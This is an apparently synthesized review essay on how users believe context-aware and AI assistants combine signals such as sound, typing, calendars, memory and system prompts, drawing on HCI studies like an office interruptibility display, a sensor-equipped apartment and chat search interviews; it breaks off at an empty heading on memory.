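# How users think AI assistants combine several signals, and what that does to their ability to predict and correct them

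## What does it mean for an assistant to combine several signals?

Many computer systems are context-aware, which means they adapt to their user's situation, usually by using sensor data that the user did not deliberately enter. For example, a phone goes quiet because its owner has walked into a meeting, or a house adjusts its heating to the people in it. People see what the system does and have to guess why. Research on human-computer interaction has studied these guesses, particularly whether people think a system responds to one signal or several, and whether their beliefs help them predict its behavior and correct its mistakes.

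In the survey *Proactive Computing*, Lee (2026) orders systems by how much they do unasked. A reactive system waits for a request. A context-aware system adjusts to the present situation, often by fixed rules, and a predictive system estimates what will happen next. A proactive assistant also decides when to offer help. This makes it harder for users to guess what the assistant is doing, because they make no request that would tell them when it is deciding.

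A signal is any piece of information a system may use in a decision, such as sound in a room, the time, or an earlier message. Signals come from sensors, which can be devices or programs, such as software that logs keystrokes. Decision rules mostly work on features, which are quantities the system computes from one or more signals. In *How it Works*, a field study in an office, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) built a door display that estimated whether a manager could be interrupted. Their software collected keyboard and mouse events, window events, nearby wireless access points and audio. It then tried simple operations on these signals, using the current value, the values over a recent period, or whether a value was above or below a learned threshold. People could not interpret the results, so the researchers labelled one computed property of the room's sound "talking detected". Such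 labels are convenient but can mislead, since a speech detector may well respond to a radio.

A combination rule turns several features into one decision. A user's mental model is their own account of how a system works, which they use to explain and predict what it does. Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, argues that people form these models by using a system, and that the models need not be technically accurate so long as they work. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give an example of a model that doesn't work, in which a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list (a list meant for the version-control software) and so sends confidential data to an outside company. They also complain that researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory", an informal explanation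 of a technology that people build from experience and hearsay.

### One office display, four rules

Suppose a display outside an office uses three features to show whether the manager is busy or free. Talking is 1 if a microphone picks up speech and 0 if not. Keyboard activity runs from 0 (no typing) to 1 (constant typing). Calendar is 1 during a scheduled event and 0 otherwise.

One way to combine them is a weighted sum, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold:

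score = 0.5 × talking + 0.3 × keyboard + 0.2 × calendar

The display shows busy if the score is 0.5 or more. A priority list instead checks features in order and uses only the first one that applies. For example, it shows busy if there is talking, busy if there is no talking but there is a calendar event, and free otherwise. A simpler display might use only talking. A display could also use an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, it could show busy only if there is talking during a calendar event.

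| Situation | Weighted sum | Priority list | Talking alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant typing and a calendar event, no talking | busy (0.5) | busy | free | free |
| Calendar event only | free (0.2) | busy | free | free |
| Talking only | busy (0.5) | busy | busy | free |

The weighted sum is the only rule here that uses all three features, and in the top row the total only just reaches the threshold. If the manager types a little less steadily, at 0.9, the total drops to 0.47 and the display changes to free, but nobody in the corridor can see why.

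Both entries in the priority list lead to "busy", so swapping them would change nothing. Order matters when entries disagree. For instance, if the list began with "door open means free", that entry would override everything below it.

Whether signals interact also depends on whether we look at the score or the display. They don't interact in the weighted score, because a calendar event adds 0.2 whatever the other signals are. But the display changes only when the score crosses a threshold, so the event's visible effect depends on the other signals. In a quiet office, a calendar event turns the display to busy if the manager is typing constantly but makes no visible difference if she is not typing at all.

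Suppose the display uses the weighted sum and four colleagues try to predict it in three cases. Ruth thinks it uses the priority list, and she gets only the calendar-only case wrong. Tom thinks only talking counts, and he gets only the case of typing during a calendar event wrong. He scores the same as Ruth, although he names one signal and she names two. Inga names the same two signals as Ruth but thinks the display uses the interaction, and she gets only one case right. Paul names all three signals and knows that the display adds them up, but he thinks each counts for a third. When the manager is talking and nothing else is happening, Paul's total is a third, so he expects the display to show "free", but it shows "busy".

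Paul has the right signals and the right kind of rule but still predicts wrongly. Tom is wrong about how the assistant works, but his one-signal theory agrees with the weighted sum in every possible situation except constant typing during a silent calendar event. He could therefore walk past that door for weeks and predict correctly each time.

### What a current assistant takes in

Current designs are too complex to fit on an index card, unlike a rule with three features and a threshold. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that is meant to speak up when its user can finally meet an earlier need. For example, the user might run out of oat milk and pass a grocery store hours or days later. The assistant takes in first-person video, audio and phone notifications, along with a description of the user's habits, preferences and background, and a record of past events.

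Software first turns the video and sound into text. One model describes each clip in two or three sentences, and another transcribes the speech and separates the user's voice from other people's. The system then fetches ten past events from the record. It picks two because they resemble the present scene and the other eight mainly through cues. Cues are short notes that a language model wrote when it stored an event, describing the situations or times in which that event might matter again. A second language model reads the present scene, the personal description and the ten events, and either offers help or stays silent.

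The combination rule is therefore part of a trained network, so there is no short list of weights to show anyone. The network writes out some reasoning before its decision, but that text may or may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that names the features that actually drove the decision.

It is clearer that the rule ought to compute an interaction, because help is due only if a need has arisen, is still unmet, and can be met now. Xu and colleagues test for this by writing each story in four versions. Help is due in only one of them, because in the others the chance to act never comes, the user has already met the need, or the need never arose. When the stories were told in text, the assistant chose correctly whether to speak 90.0% of the time, and it spoke up in 4.3% of the cases that called for silence. It gave the right help for two thirds of the needs.

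Much of this is hidden from users. Each story contains 200 events, and on average 114.5 of them happen between the moment a need arises and the time to act on it. Someone who hears a reminder outside a shop can see the shop, but the event that made it relevant may have happened days earlier.

Xu and colleagues also removed inputs one at a time, on a version of the test with real video and audio. Their main score, which penalises both missed help and unwanted help, stood at 65.5 out of 100 with everything in place. It fell by 20.0 points without video, 4.9 without audio and 5.1 without the personal description. It is tempting to read such figures as weights, and the office display shows why that would be a mistake. Take talking out of the weighted sum, and one of the three situations in the table changes its answer. Take out the keyboard instead, and again one changes. The same goes for the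 calendar. The three losses are equal and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing an input measures how often it tipped the balance in the cases at hand, which depends on the cases as much as on the rule. (The cases here were clips matched to scripted events. Nobody wore the assistant through an ordinary day.)

### How researchers find out what users believe

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. A researcher's description of one is, in Norman's phrase, "a model of a model", and it depends on how the researcher obtained it.

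Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods for studying mental models into four families. In the first, the researcher leads, using interviews and open-ended questionnaires. In the second, participants lead, either by talking while they use the system (think-aloud) or by explaining it to someone else (teach-back). The third uses comprehension scales and prediction tests to get definite judgements. The fourth uses drawing and card-sorting tasks, which produce an object the researcher can analyse. Each family is based on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so results from different families are hard to compare.

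In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy reviewed 88 studies and found that the type of system and the habits of a research community shaped researchers' choice of method more than theory did. They also use an older distinction between beliefs about how a system behaves, such as "It goes red when people talk", and beliefs about how it works inside, such as "It adds up points". Answering the question of how signals combine mostly requires beliefs of the second kind.

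An interview can uncover them if it breaks the question into parts. Tullio and colleagues asked their office workers which sensors the display used, how important each one was, and how the system turned them into an estimate. They then had the workers check their answers against what they had seen the display do. A researcher who stops after the first question has a list of signals but not the rule for combining them, and could not tell Ruth from Inga.

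A drawing can show relations that a list leaves out, such as arrows from the microphone and the calendar leading into the same box, but it may not show how well someone can predict or operate the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to measuring whether people understand AI systems, cites a study in which people with adequate diagrams did no better at predicting. It cites another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. It recommends using more than one method to measure understanding.

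Prediction tests, in which the researcher describes a situation and asks what the system will do, come closest to what a mental model is for. Later researchers have run them on sensor-based systems. But a person can answer correctly without knowing the reason, as *Micro-entries* (2020) points out. Both that paper and the 2018 guide recommend asking for a confidence rating and an explanation in the person's own words. The guide adds that researchers need a clear rationale for the cases they choose. In the office example, Tom would get full marks on a test that covered just "calendar only" and "talking only", and his mistake would show only if the test included typing during a calendar event.

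Tullio and colleagues relied mainly on interviews, but they acknowledge a weakness of this method, citing Norman's claim that asking people what they think is less reliable than gathering evidence while they do something or solve a problem. Norman had calculator users think aloud as they worked through arithmetic problems, and questioned them afterwards. They pressed the clear button several times before each new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. When a problem required clearing the display halfway through, one user was reluctant to press the same button, fearing it would also erase the stored numbers. Their behavior revealed doubts about the button that a direct question about what it does might have missed.

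Another, more general reason for caution comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed experiments on how well people report what influenced their own judgements and behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the mental process behind these and name whatever cause seems plausible. Their reports are accurate when the true cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. In one experiment, writing essays against their own opinions led people to change their views. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

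That evidence concerns people's insight into their own minds rather than their beliefs about a machine, so not all of it applies here, but two parts seem to. First, when an office worker says that the display made her turn back, she is explaining her own decision, and her explanation may be wrong. Second, asking people what they believed about a system last month is a worse way to study how their mental model changes than asking for their whole account afresh at each interview, as Tullio and colleagues did.

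Plausibility may also influence what people say about the device itself. Someone who would check a calendar before knocking is likely to name the calendar when asked what the display uses. If the same person then sees a meeting on the calendar, hears no voices and walks up to the door expecting the display to show free, they are acting on a belief closer to Tom's. Still, the 2018 guide is less pessimistic than Nisbett and Wilson about what people can report. It says that people can describe their understanding if a guided task supports them, and that different methods can converge.

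Watching what people do also has a weakness, because the same action can have different causes. A worker who knocks while the display shows busy may distrust the display or may have urgent news. Tullio and colleagues therefore put a short survey on the display, asking people whether they had based the decision to interrupt on the display, the manager's situation or the importance of the message. In later interviews, the researchers used the answers to help people reconstruct what had happened at the door.

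## Do users believe that a sensing assistant uses several signals?

In the office study by Tullio and colleagues, seven of the eight workers thought that the display outside their manager's door used several inputs. They disagreed about how it turned those inputs into a colour, and only three described anything like the real system. Other evidence is more limited. One man who spent ten days in an apartment full of sensors assumed that its reminders took his situation into account. More recently, the developers of an assistant for smart glasses asked people whether they liked its help, but not what they thought had triggered it.

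### The office and its display

Tullio and colleagues ran a six-week study with four managers and nine of their direct reports, all from a university's human resources department. None of them knew anything about programming or machine learning. One worker left after two weeks because of a hectic schedule. The participants worked in two buildings a block apart, and people in different buildings had little contact. The researchers asked only the workers how they thought the display worked. Managers could watch their own estimates all day and even change them, so they would learn things about them that workers walking past the display would not.

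The workers already had a way to decide whether to interrupt. They looked at the door first, and if it was closed they stayed away. If it was open, they listened for talking. If they heard any, they considered who was in the room, what the conversation was about and how urgent their own business was. They took a chat about last night's football as an invitation to come in, but not a business call. Some also checked the manager's online calendar to save a walk down the hall. So the workers combined several signals themselves, and the signals interacted, because the effect of hearing voices depended on the topic.

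The display worked from only a microphone and activity on the manager's computer, so it could detect very little of this. It had no sensor for the door, for whether anyone was in the room, or for who was talking and about what, and it did not read the manager's schedule. For three months before the displays went up, software had asked each manager once an hour how interruptible they were, and a statistical model for each manager learned which patterns in the signals went with which answers. On answers held back from training, the models were right between 93.8% and 98.2% of the time.

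The workers saw a 12-inch screen filled with one colour, from red for "do not interrupt" to green for "come in". A scale underneath showed where the estimate fell, with yellow in the middle for uncertain estimates. The colours copied the red and green sides of ceramic door tags that the department had once used for the same purpose. If the manager's computer had sent nothing for ten minutes, usually because it was off, the screen showed a test pattern. The researchers froze the models after training, so the models did not change while the workers were trying to understand them.

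One group saw only the colour and the scale. The other group also saw up to three features that contributed most to the current estimate, each with an icon such as a keyboard or a loudspeaker. Tullio and colleagues expected this second group to understand the system better. However, they could only show features that they could put into words, so the display left out others that the models used but that made little sense to anyone. For one manager, estimates based only on the features the researchers could name were right 86.5% of the time, against 98.2% for the full model.

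Each worker gave five interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. The first took place before the displays went up and included a question about how such a system might work. The other four followed about a week apart.

### Four accounts of the same display

The researchers sorted the workers' descriptions into four kinds.

| What the worker thought the display did | Workers | Of these, saw the features |
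|---|---|---|
| Went through a list of yes-or-no rules | 2 | 1 |
| Showed a colour that the manager chose by hand | 1 | 1 |
| Worked out what the manager was doing and looked it up in a ranked list | 2 | 1 |
| Compared current activity with the manager's average | 3 | 1 |

One of the two workers who believed in rules described them. If the computer is off, the display shows the test pattern. If the computer is on and the manager is on the phone, the display goes bright red. If she is not on the phone but there are voices in the room, it goes red. If there are no voices but there is an event on the calendar, it also goes red. More checks follow, and if none of them applies, the display shows green. Neither worker could fully explain where the rules came from, but both assumed that the training months had played a part.

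This is a priority list of at least four signals. A calendar event makes no difference if there are already voices in the room, and two weak signals can never add up to a strong one.

The two workers who believed in a ranked list thought the system first used its sensors to recognise an activity and then looked up how important that activity was. Browsing the web would rank low, and working on a large report or spreadsheet would rank high. One of them compared the recognition step to a tree of yes-or-no questions, which is roughly how a decision tree, a standard machine learning technique, works. In this account, the system may need to combine several signals to recognise "writing a report", but only one activity then sets the colour.

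Both workers added special cases. One thought a calendar appointment would override whatever activity the system had recognised. The other had seen a display change colour several times in a short period and added a "confused" state to explain it.

The other three workers who believed in several inputs thought the system compared the current amount of typing, mouse movement and sound with what was normal for the manager. Two of them described a departure from the average, and one of these called the average "a baseline". The third described a vaguer "calculation", also based on past statistics. Tullio and colleagues judged this kind of account the closest to the real system, because it drew on past data and let several signals influence the estimate at once, some more than others. They add that nobody's account matched the system completely.

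The remaining worker believed, from the first week to the last, that the manager set the colour from inside the office. When an interviewer asked why the display would show red while the manager was free, the worker guessed that the manager had finished what she was doing but had not yet hit the key. The belief had some basis, since the managers had used a window on their computers to report how interruptible they were during training, but that window was gone before the displays arrived. This worker also doubted that a computer could capture everything that makes someone interruptible.

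This worker believed that many factors went into the colour but that the manager weighed them, so it would be wrong to count the worker as believing in only one signal. The worker saw the contributing features on the screen each day and thought they were there to justify the manager's choice of colour and to help visitors decide whether to respect it.

The four accounts lead to different expectations even in ordinary situations. Suppose the manager is alone and typing hard at a long report, with no phone call and an empty calendar. Someone who believes in the rules above would expect green, unless another rule covers typing. Someone who believes in the ranked list would expect red, because a report is important work. Under the averages theory, the color depends on how much this manager usually types, and under the manual theory, it depends on which key she last pressed. Tullio and colleagues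 did not ask the workers about cases like this and then compare their answers with the display, so nobody knows which of the eight workers would have predicted the display best.

The seven out of eight users who thought that several signals mattered therefore held quite different beliefs about how the assistant used them. Two thought that one signal determined the result each time. Only three thought that the levels of several signals fed into a single result, which is what a designer would normally mean by combining them.

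### Why the accounts did not change

The workers' accounts kept much the same structure from one interview to the next. When an account did change, the worker had added an input, dropped one, or attached a condition for a special case. This stability surprised Tullio and colleagues, who had expected people to revise their theories as they saw more of the display and heard what their coworkers thought. But the workers hardly talked to each other about the display. Some worried that doing so would be cheating, although the researchers had not discouraged it.

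Seeing the contributing features did not seem to help either. As the table shows, two of the three workers with the most accurate kind of account had seen only the colour. Tullio and colleagues think this is probably because the screen listed features without showing how they related to one another or to the training. Someone who reads "talking detected" and "keyboard active" learns of two signals, but those labels fit a list of rules, a sum, or a manager explaining herself equally well.

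They also considered cognitive lockup, an idea from research on people who operate complex machinery, in which an operator holds on to a theory by making each new event fit it. The worker with the manual theory did something similar. But the idea applies to experts who have good reason to be sure of themselves, and several of these workers said at the end that they had little confidence in their own accounts. So a worker could keep the same account for weeks without being convinced of it, perhaps because nothing they saw at the door gave them a better one.

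### Which signals the workers named

Workers most often named the calendar, talking, and the keyboard and mouse as sensors. Talking was important in the models of all four managers, and the keyboard or mouse was influential for three. Naming the calendar was mostly a mistake, because the system never read anybody's schedule. For one manager, however, it mattered whether calendar windows were open on the screen. A worker who said "it uses the calendar" about that manager would have been partly right, but probably not for the reason they had in mind.

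The workers' lists of sensors became shorter as the study went on, and the change was statistically significant. In the final week, workers still named an average of 1.75 of the sensors they had named in the first week. The number of correct sensors barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. Most of the sensors they dropped were therefore incorrect, which raised the share of correct ones on their lists. That increase was also significant when the researchers compared the first two interviews with the last three.

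Workers kept an average of 1.75 of their original sensors and ended with an average of 2.0 correct ones, so some of the correct sensors in the final week must have been new. At least a few workers had learned something in between, rather than only dropping wrong guesses.

Although their lists had become shorter, workers still named two correct sensors on average at the end, and the structure of their accounts had not become simpler. These findings do not support the idea that people were moving towards a one-signal theory.

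People did not always have good reasons for ruling out a sensor. One worker correctly ruled out cameras because they would be "too Big Brother", but she or he was judging what an employer would dare to install, not how the display behaved. Another worker had a conversation in her manager's office, noticed afterwards that the display had not changed, and concluded that the system did not use audio, although it did for every manager.

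Her test would have been reasonable if talking were the only signal. In the previous section's weighted sum, however, constant typing during a calendar event is already enough for "busy", so talking makes no visible difference. The real screen had shades between red and green, which gave a careful observer a better chance of noticing a difference, but an estimate already near one end could change only slightly. The microphone may also have missed the conversation. Whatever the cause, she gave up a correct belief because of one observation that did not count against it.

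Workers who saw contributing features on the screen learned about new sensors but then forgot them. Except for audio, they almost never mentioned a sensor the week after learning about it from the display. The forgotten sensors included those for changes in the active window, nearby wireless access points, and keyboard and mouse activity. Tullio and colleagues suggest that people may need to see such information many more times to remember it, or that technical events are harder to remember than conversations, e-mail and calendars. On the study's measures, the group that saw the features did not name fewer sensors, or more correct ones, than the group that did not see them.

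The number of signals a person names depends partly on when somebody asks. An interviewer who came on the day a worker read the screen might have recorded a longer and more accurate list than one who came a week later, even if reading it had no lasting effect on what the worker believed.

### How far eight interviews can carry the claim

The study had eight participants, all from one department and using one kind of device. Only four people used each version of the display, so the study would have missed anything but a very large benefit. The feature display did not quickly fix the problem, but it may still have made a difference.

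The interview questions may also have encouraged the main result, because they assumed that the assistant combined several sensors. A participant who thought that only talking mattered would have had to reject that assumption each time. The worker with the manual theory did reject it, and the assumption cannot explain why the others described such different rules. But the questions could well have led some participants to add a sensor or two to their lists. The researchers then grouped the descriptions by similarity, and they report no check of the groupings by a second person.

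It is also unclear how much the workers used the display, and people who rarely rely on a device have little reason to improve their understanding of how it works. Visitors filled in 43 of the short surveys on the screens, 29 of them in the first two weeks. Nineteen were anonymous, and two people from outside the study had completed several of the anonymous ones. Visitors reported relying on the display to decide whether to interrupt in only nine surveys. On a five-point scale, average agreement with the display's estimate was 2.75, and average confidence in relying on it alone was 3.0.

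These ratings look low beside models that were right more than 90% of the time. But the models were trained on answers that managers gave on their own computers, and a manager who was out presumably could not answer. The display could not detect an empty office, and workers often complained about this in the interviews. Seven participants returned fifteen follow-up surveys by e-mail. They agreed with the display's estimate in eight surveys, thought it was too cautious in five, and in two reported that the manager had left while the display showed that she could be interrupted.

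This made the workers' task harder. Many of the mistakes they saw happened because the system lacked a signal, and it is difficult to work out how a device combines its inputs when its most obvious errors have a different cause.

The study did not test whether any of these beliefs were useful. The interviewers did not give visitors a prediction task, and visitors had no way to correct the display.

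### One man in an apartment full of sensors

The office workers' belief in several inputs was partly right, but the user of a home reminder system credited that system with more inputs than it often used. *Cracking the Black Box* (Burns and Intille, 2009), the slides of a talk from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mentions a pilot study of the system, with reminders given as speech or other sounds. The user assumed that the system was "context sensitive" and expected it to take account of the time of day, his location and what he was doing.

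This appears to be the study described in *Observations From a Case Study on User Adaptive Reminders for Medication Adherence*, a 2008 conference paper by Kaushik, Intille and Larson. In that study, one volunteer lived in the group's research apartment for ten days. In both accounts, the user called some reminders "absurd" and wrote himself a "cheat sheet", with notes about turning down the shades and taking a call from someone called J. The slides refer to the chapter *Deploying context-aware health technology at home* (Intille, Kaushik and Rockinson, 2009), whose acknowledgements thank a single participant in the medication study.

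*The design and evaluation of a mobile handheld intervention* (Kaushik, 2005), a master's thesis, and *User-adaptive reminders for home-based medical tasks* (Kaushik, Intille and Larsen, 2008), a journal article, are also about the ten-day stay. In total, five publications are about the same man, so treating the pilot and the case study as separate evidence would count him twice.

He was 50 years old, had an advanced degree in a non-technical subject and mostly worked at home. In the apartment, 72 switches registered when furniture and appliances were opened, closed or turned on. The taps had flow sensors, and he wore motion sensors on both wrists and one ankle. He had 24 simulated medical tasks each day, and a mobile device reminded him of them. To take a pill, for example, he held down a button for about as long as it would take to fetch and swallow one.

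Half of the tasks had reminders at fixed times. For the other half, Kaushik and colleagues programmed the system to wait up to several hours for a convenient moment. At first, it gave a reminder only if he was very close to the place where he had to do the task, such as next to the medicine. As time passed, the system relaxed this condition, so entering the right room might be enough. Towards the end, getting up after a long spell in front of the television could also trigger the reminder. If none of this happened, the reminder came when the time ran out.

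These adaptive reminders combined several signals, two of which interacted. Whether walking into the kitchen set off a reminder depended on how much time was left. The fixed reminders depended only on the clock.

The researchers did not tell him there were two kinds, or how the adaptive kind worked. He came up with the phrase "context sensitive" on his own. He was puzzled when reminders for bedtime tasks arrived while he was still watching television in the living room, and these were the ones he called absurd. He said he had often wondered whether time alone triggered the reminders, but had thought the system would be more advanced than that.

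Time alone correctly explained half of the reminders. The participant considered this explanation but rejected it because he overestimated the system. He changed his behaviour to "fool" it, which Kaushik and colleagues report was counter-productive because he did not understand how it worked.

He did the task within five minutes of acknowledging a reminder 96% of the time when his location had triggered it, but only 8% of the time when the clock had. Yet Kaushik and colleagues do not report that he ever distinguished the two kinds. He seems to have looked for one explanation for all the reminders, and the system sometimes failed to recognise what he was doing, which would have made any explanation harder to find.

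His case is weak evidence about other people. He had stayed in the apartment before, so he knew that it was full of sensors, and he was wearing three of them. The device also commented on things he had just done, such as when it told him to disinfect his hands after he came home. Anyone in his position would have concluded that the system used more than the time, as it did for half of the tasks.

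The detail about time, location and activity is also less well supported than the rest, because it comes from one line on the slides. The conference paper includes his phrase and his complaint about bedtime reminders, which fits an expectation that the system should know where he was and what he was doing. Neither source explains how he thought the system combined these signals, so we can't compare his view with the office workers' rules and averages.

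### What people want an assistant to consider

Newer assistants use many more signals than speech and typing. Their developers do ask users for opinions, but the questions tend to be about what users like. For example, *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant built for smart glasses and a phone. It uses video, sound, movement, location and a description of the user's preferences to decide when to offer help, such as bus times near a stop or a price comparison in a shop.

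Twenty people with an average age of 24 recorded 92 hours of their daily lives for the project. Afterwards they rated the help that ProAgent and three competing systems had generated from recordings like these. More than 85% agreed that ProAgent's timing was appropriate, 75% found its help useful, and 75% did not find it intrusive. Although they were judging its suggestions after the fact and had not used it in daily life, 85% were positive about doing so.

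In their comments, several participants said they liked that ProAgent left them alone while they were just browsing and offered shopping help when they showed interest in a product. They found the competing systems more intrusive. Some of those had offered help with a subway advertisement while the person was looking at their phone. Yang and colleagues conclude that before offering help, an assistant should look for signs that the user intends to do something, as well as for a relevant object or situation.

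That lesson is about what people want, and the researchers inferred it from the comments. It isn't evidence that the participants believed ProAgent combined several signals. The questionnaire's six questions covered previous experience with such assistants, timing, usefulness, intrusiveness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system. None asked what people thought had made the assistant speak up. Nine in ten participants had never used a proactive assistant before, so they had little experience on which to base an opinion.

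ProAgent's method of judging interest shows how far what users want from an assistant can differ from what they believe about how it works. The software picks out distinctive points in one video frame and looks for the same points in the next. If too few match, it treats this as a sign that the wearer is walking past or turning their head, and holds back the suggestion. It treats a steady picture as a sign of attention, but someone who stops in front of a shelf of headphones while thinking about something else also produces a steady picture.

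A participant who says "It helped when I was interested" may think that the glasses follow their eyes, that the software has worked out their shopping habits, or that it reacts whenever they stand still. They may also have no theory at all. A designer can learn from the comment that the timing felt right, but not which of these the participant believes, if any.

Users' preferences often involve several conditions. Some participants wanted price comparisons for expensive products but not for cheap everyday goods. The system also gave people bus times they did not need, for stops they hardly used. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a request for delivery notices after 6 p.m. on weekdays. Anyone who asks for this can imagine a rule that depends on both the hour and the day, but the request does not show that they think their current assistant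 has one.

Xuan and colleagues also write that earlier studies suggest people judge proactive behaviour "holistically rather than along a single factor". Most of those studies used storyboards or had a hidden person play the assistant. The factors include the timing of an interruption, how much the assistant does without asking, and its tone. Tone is part of the assistant's output, not a signal it responds to. A user could care about all of these factors and still believe that the assistant works from a timer.

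The man in the apartment had assumed that the system was sensitive to context. In his final interview, though, he suggested tying reminders to things he did every day, such as opening the blinds or switching on the radio. He did not want any while he was in the bathroom, washing his hands or on his way out. People seldom ask for something they think they already have, so his suggestions, if anything, point to signals he thought the system was not using.

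## What do users think a chat assistant takes into account?

A chat assistant's answer depends on the user's message, but it may also depend on what the user said earlier, notes the assistant has kept about them, web pages, and instructions they never see. In interviews, users readily mention their own message and the internet data used to train the language model, the network that writes the answers. They mention the other signals less often, and they disagree about how the assistant's memory works. Researchers have rarely asked how users think an assistant combines these signals.

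### The signals behind an answer

A trained language model does not store anything between messages. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that anything the model did not learn in training must come from its input, and that even the earliest chatbots relied on hidden text that fed the earlier conversation back to the model. Each new message therefore reaches the model as part of a longer text. This text usually includes a system prompt, in which the operator (the company that runs the assistant) tells the model how to behave. Software may also add passages from web search results, or device data such as the user's location.

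Some assistants also have a memory of short notes about the user, which carry over to new conversations. One example note in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, records that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. The researchers compared such notes with the message that triggered them and with earlier messages and notes from the same conversation. A single note can therefore pass on several older signals in words the user never wrote.

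| Signal | What the user can usually see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | All of it | Any rewriting before a web search |
| Earlier messages in the conversation | The text on the screen | Whether the software shortened it or left parts out |
| Stored memory | A list of notes, in some assistants | Which notes affected the answer |
| Retrieved web pages | Links, if the interface shows them | Which passages the model received |
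| Operator's instructions | Nothing | The whole text |
| Device data | A permission setting | Whether the app sent the data this time |

For a study described in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT users had to open the settings and click "Personalization", then "Manage memories", to find their notes. The list shows what the assistant has stored, but not what it used.

Suppose a customer asks a supermarket's assistant for a quick dinner and it suggests a lentil curry. She may have told it last month that she was giving up meat, the supermarket may have instructed it to promote lentils, or the curry may have come up first in a web search. She would see the same answer in each case. Even if she finds a note about meat in the assistant's memory list, she won't know whether the note affected the suggestion.

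### What people think a search answer draws on

*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 people who regularly used chatbots to look things up. The researchers recruited them through their own network, and nearly all of those who gave their field worked in or studied design or computer science. Each participant thought aloud while completing four search tasks, such as replacing an ingredient in a recipe and identifying a mushroom. The researchers interviewed them before and after the tasks.

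The participants used four chat interfaces, all of which searched Google and gave the language model relevant text from the results. The first showed only the answer, and the second added links to sources. The third also showed the search query that software had written from the user's message and the conversation so far. The fourth added a line about whether the answer was in the source documents.

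The components participants named most consistently were data from the internet, a language model and their own input. The internet data they had in mind was generally the text that companies use to train the model. That text shapes every answer, but it can't explain why the same question gets a different answer in a different conversation. Five participants mentioned supporting software, such as filters for harmful content, and only three knew about system prompts and used them.

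Users seldom named the conversation history as something the assistant takes into account, but they often acted as if it was. Some started a new chat when the assistant seemed stuck, and others wrote follow-up questions that made sense only after the previous ones.

Eleven of the 16 participants were unclear about how the data, the model and their own input together produced an answer. One of them first said the system calculates the probability of the next word, and later said it finds resources in a database and assembles a response. Degachi and colleagues count such pairs of statements as contradictions. But a system that searches the web and then has a model write the answer does something close to both, so this participant may have been partly right.

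Some participants named subtler influences. Three knew that an assistant also responds to how a message is worded, and that a leading question makes it more likely to agree. Another thought answer quality varied with the number of people using the website.

The links were the most noticeable addition. Participants liked them and used them to check answers, but most did not take them as evidence that the assistant had searched the web before answering. Three people who already understood these systems better did make that inference, prompted in two cases by seeing the query together with the links. A few of the others had some reason to doubt it, because they had come across chatbots that invented links or added them after writing the answer. Chatbots that search the web have become more common since the study, so people today might interpret the links differently.

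The researchers added the query to show that the assistant used the conversation history. Many participants noticed the query but used it for something else, such as continuing their search in an ordinary search engine.

Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.00 with the plain interface, then 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 as the researchers added information. Degachi and colleagues suggest that transparency may have made people more aware of the system's errors. But everyone used the interfaces in the same order, so tiredness or an earlier bad answer could also have lowered the later ratings. The averages are also weak evidence because the study had 16 participants and their ratings varied widely.

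### Whether an agent uses earlier guesses

People's beliefs about a system are easier to check when the system is simpler. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020) did this for two signals, using a word-guessing game. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues summarised the study in a 2021 extended abstract of the same title. In the game, one player gives one-word hints about a secret word and the other tries to guess it. The researchers trained an AI agent called WordBot to play with people.

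They divided an accurate mental model of WordBot into three components. The first, global behaviour, covers how it plays over a whole game and from one game to the next. The second, knowledge distribution, covers which topics it handles well. The third, local behaviour, covers the kinds of hint it gives, such as synonyms or opposites. When giving hints, WordBot did not use earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints in response to wrong guesses.

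The researchers worked this out partly by analysing the hints, because WordBot's behaviour was hard to predict from its design. It had access to a database with plenty of information about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". A player who knew exactly what WordBot's inputs were would still have expected much better hints.

In the first study, 11 people recruited from IBM played ten games each, alone or in pairs, while thinking aloud. They gave hints in half the games and guessed in the other half. Of the 100 remarks the researchers classified, 12 were about how much the agent remembered or how much weight later hints and guesses received. One player said, "I guess I need to look at all four of these equally." That seems to describe how the player meant to treat the hints, not what they thought the agent did.

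In the second study, 89 people played five or ten rounds online, always as the guesser, and then answered questions about WordBot. Gero and colleagues compared players who had won at least the median number of rounds with those who had won fewer.

| Belief about WordBot | Winners' average rating | Losers' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| It adjusts its hints to the player's guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| It remembers past games | 3.6 | 4.4 |
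| Many of its hints are opposites | 3.5 | 4.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The less successful players overestimated how much WordBot used the signals in the first two beliefs, while the winners tended to be unsure or to suspect that it did not use them. People who had played ten rounds gave much the same answers as people who had played five, so more practice did not make their beliefs more accurate.

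These results do not show that accurate beliefs helped people win. A player who expects each hint to correct the last guess might do worse by looking for a message that is not there. But a player who keeps guessing wrongly also sees more hints follow wrong guesses, and might come to believe the two are connected.

The study also doesn't show whether players thought the agent used all the hints so far or only the latest. The agent guessed from hints only in the think-aloud games, and Gero and colleagues do not break down the 12 remarks about memory and weight. None of the survey questions they report covers this either. The researchers asked players whether WordBot adjusted its hints to guesses, but not whether it considered one guess or several.

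### What people think memory does

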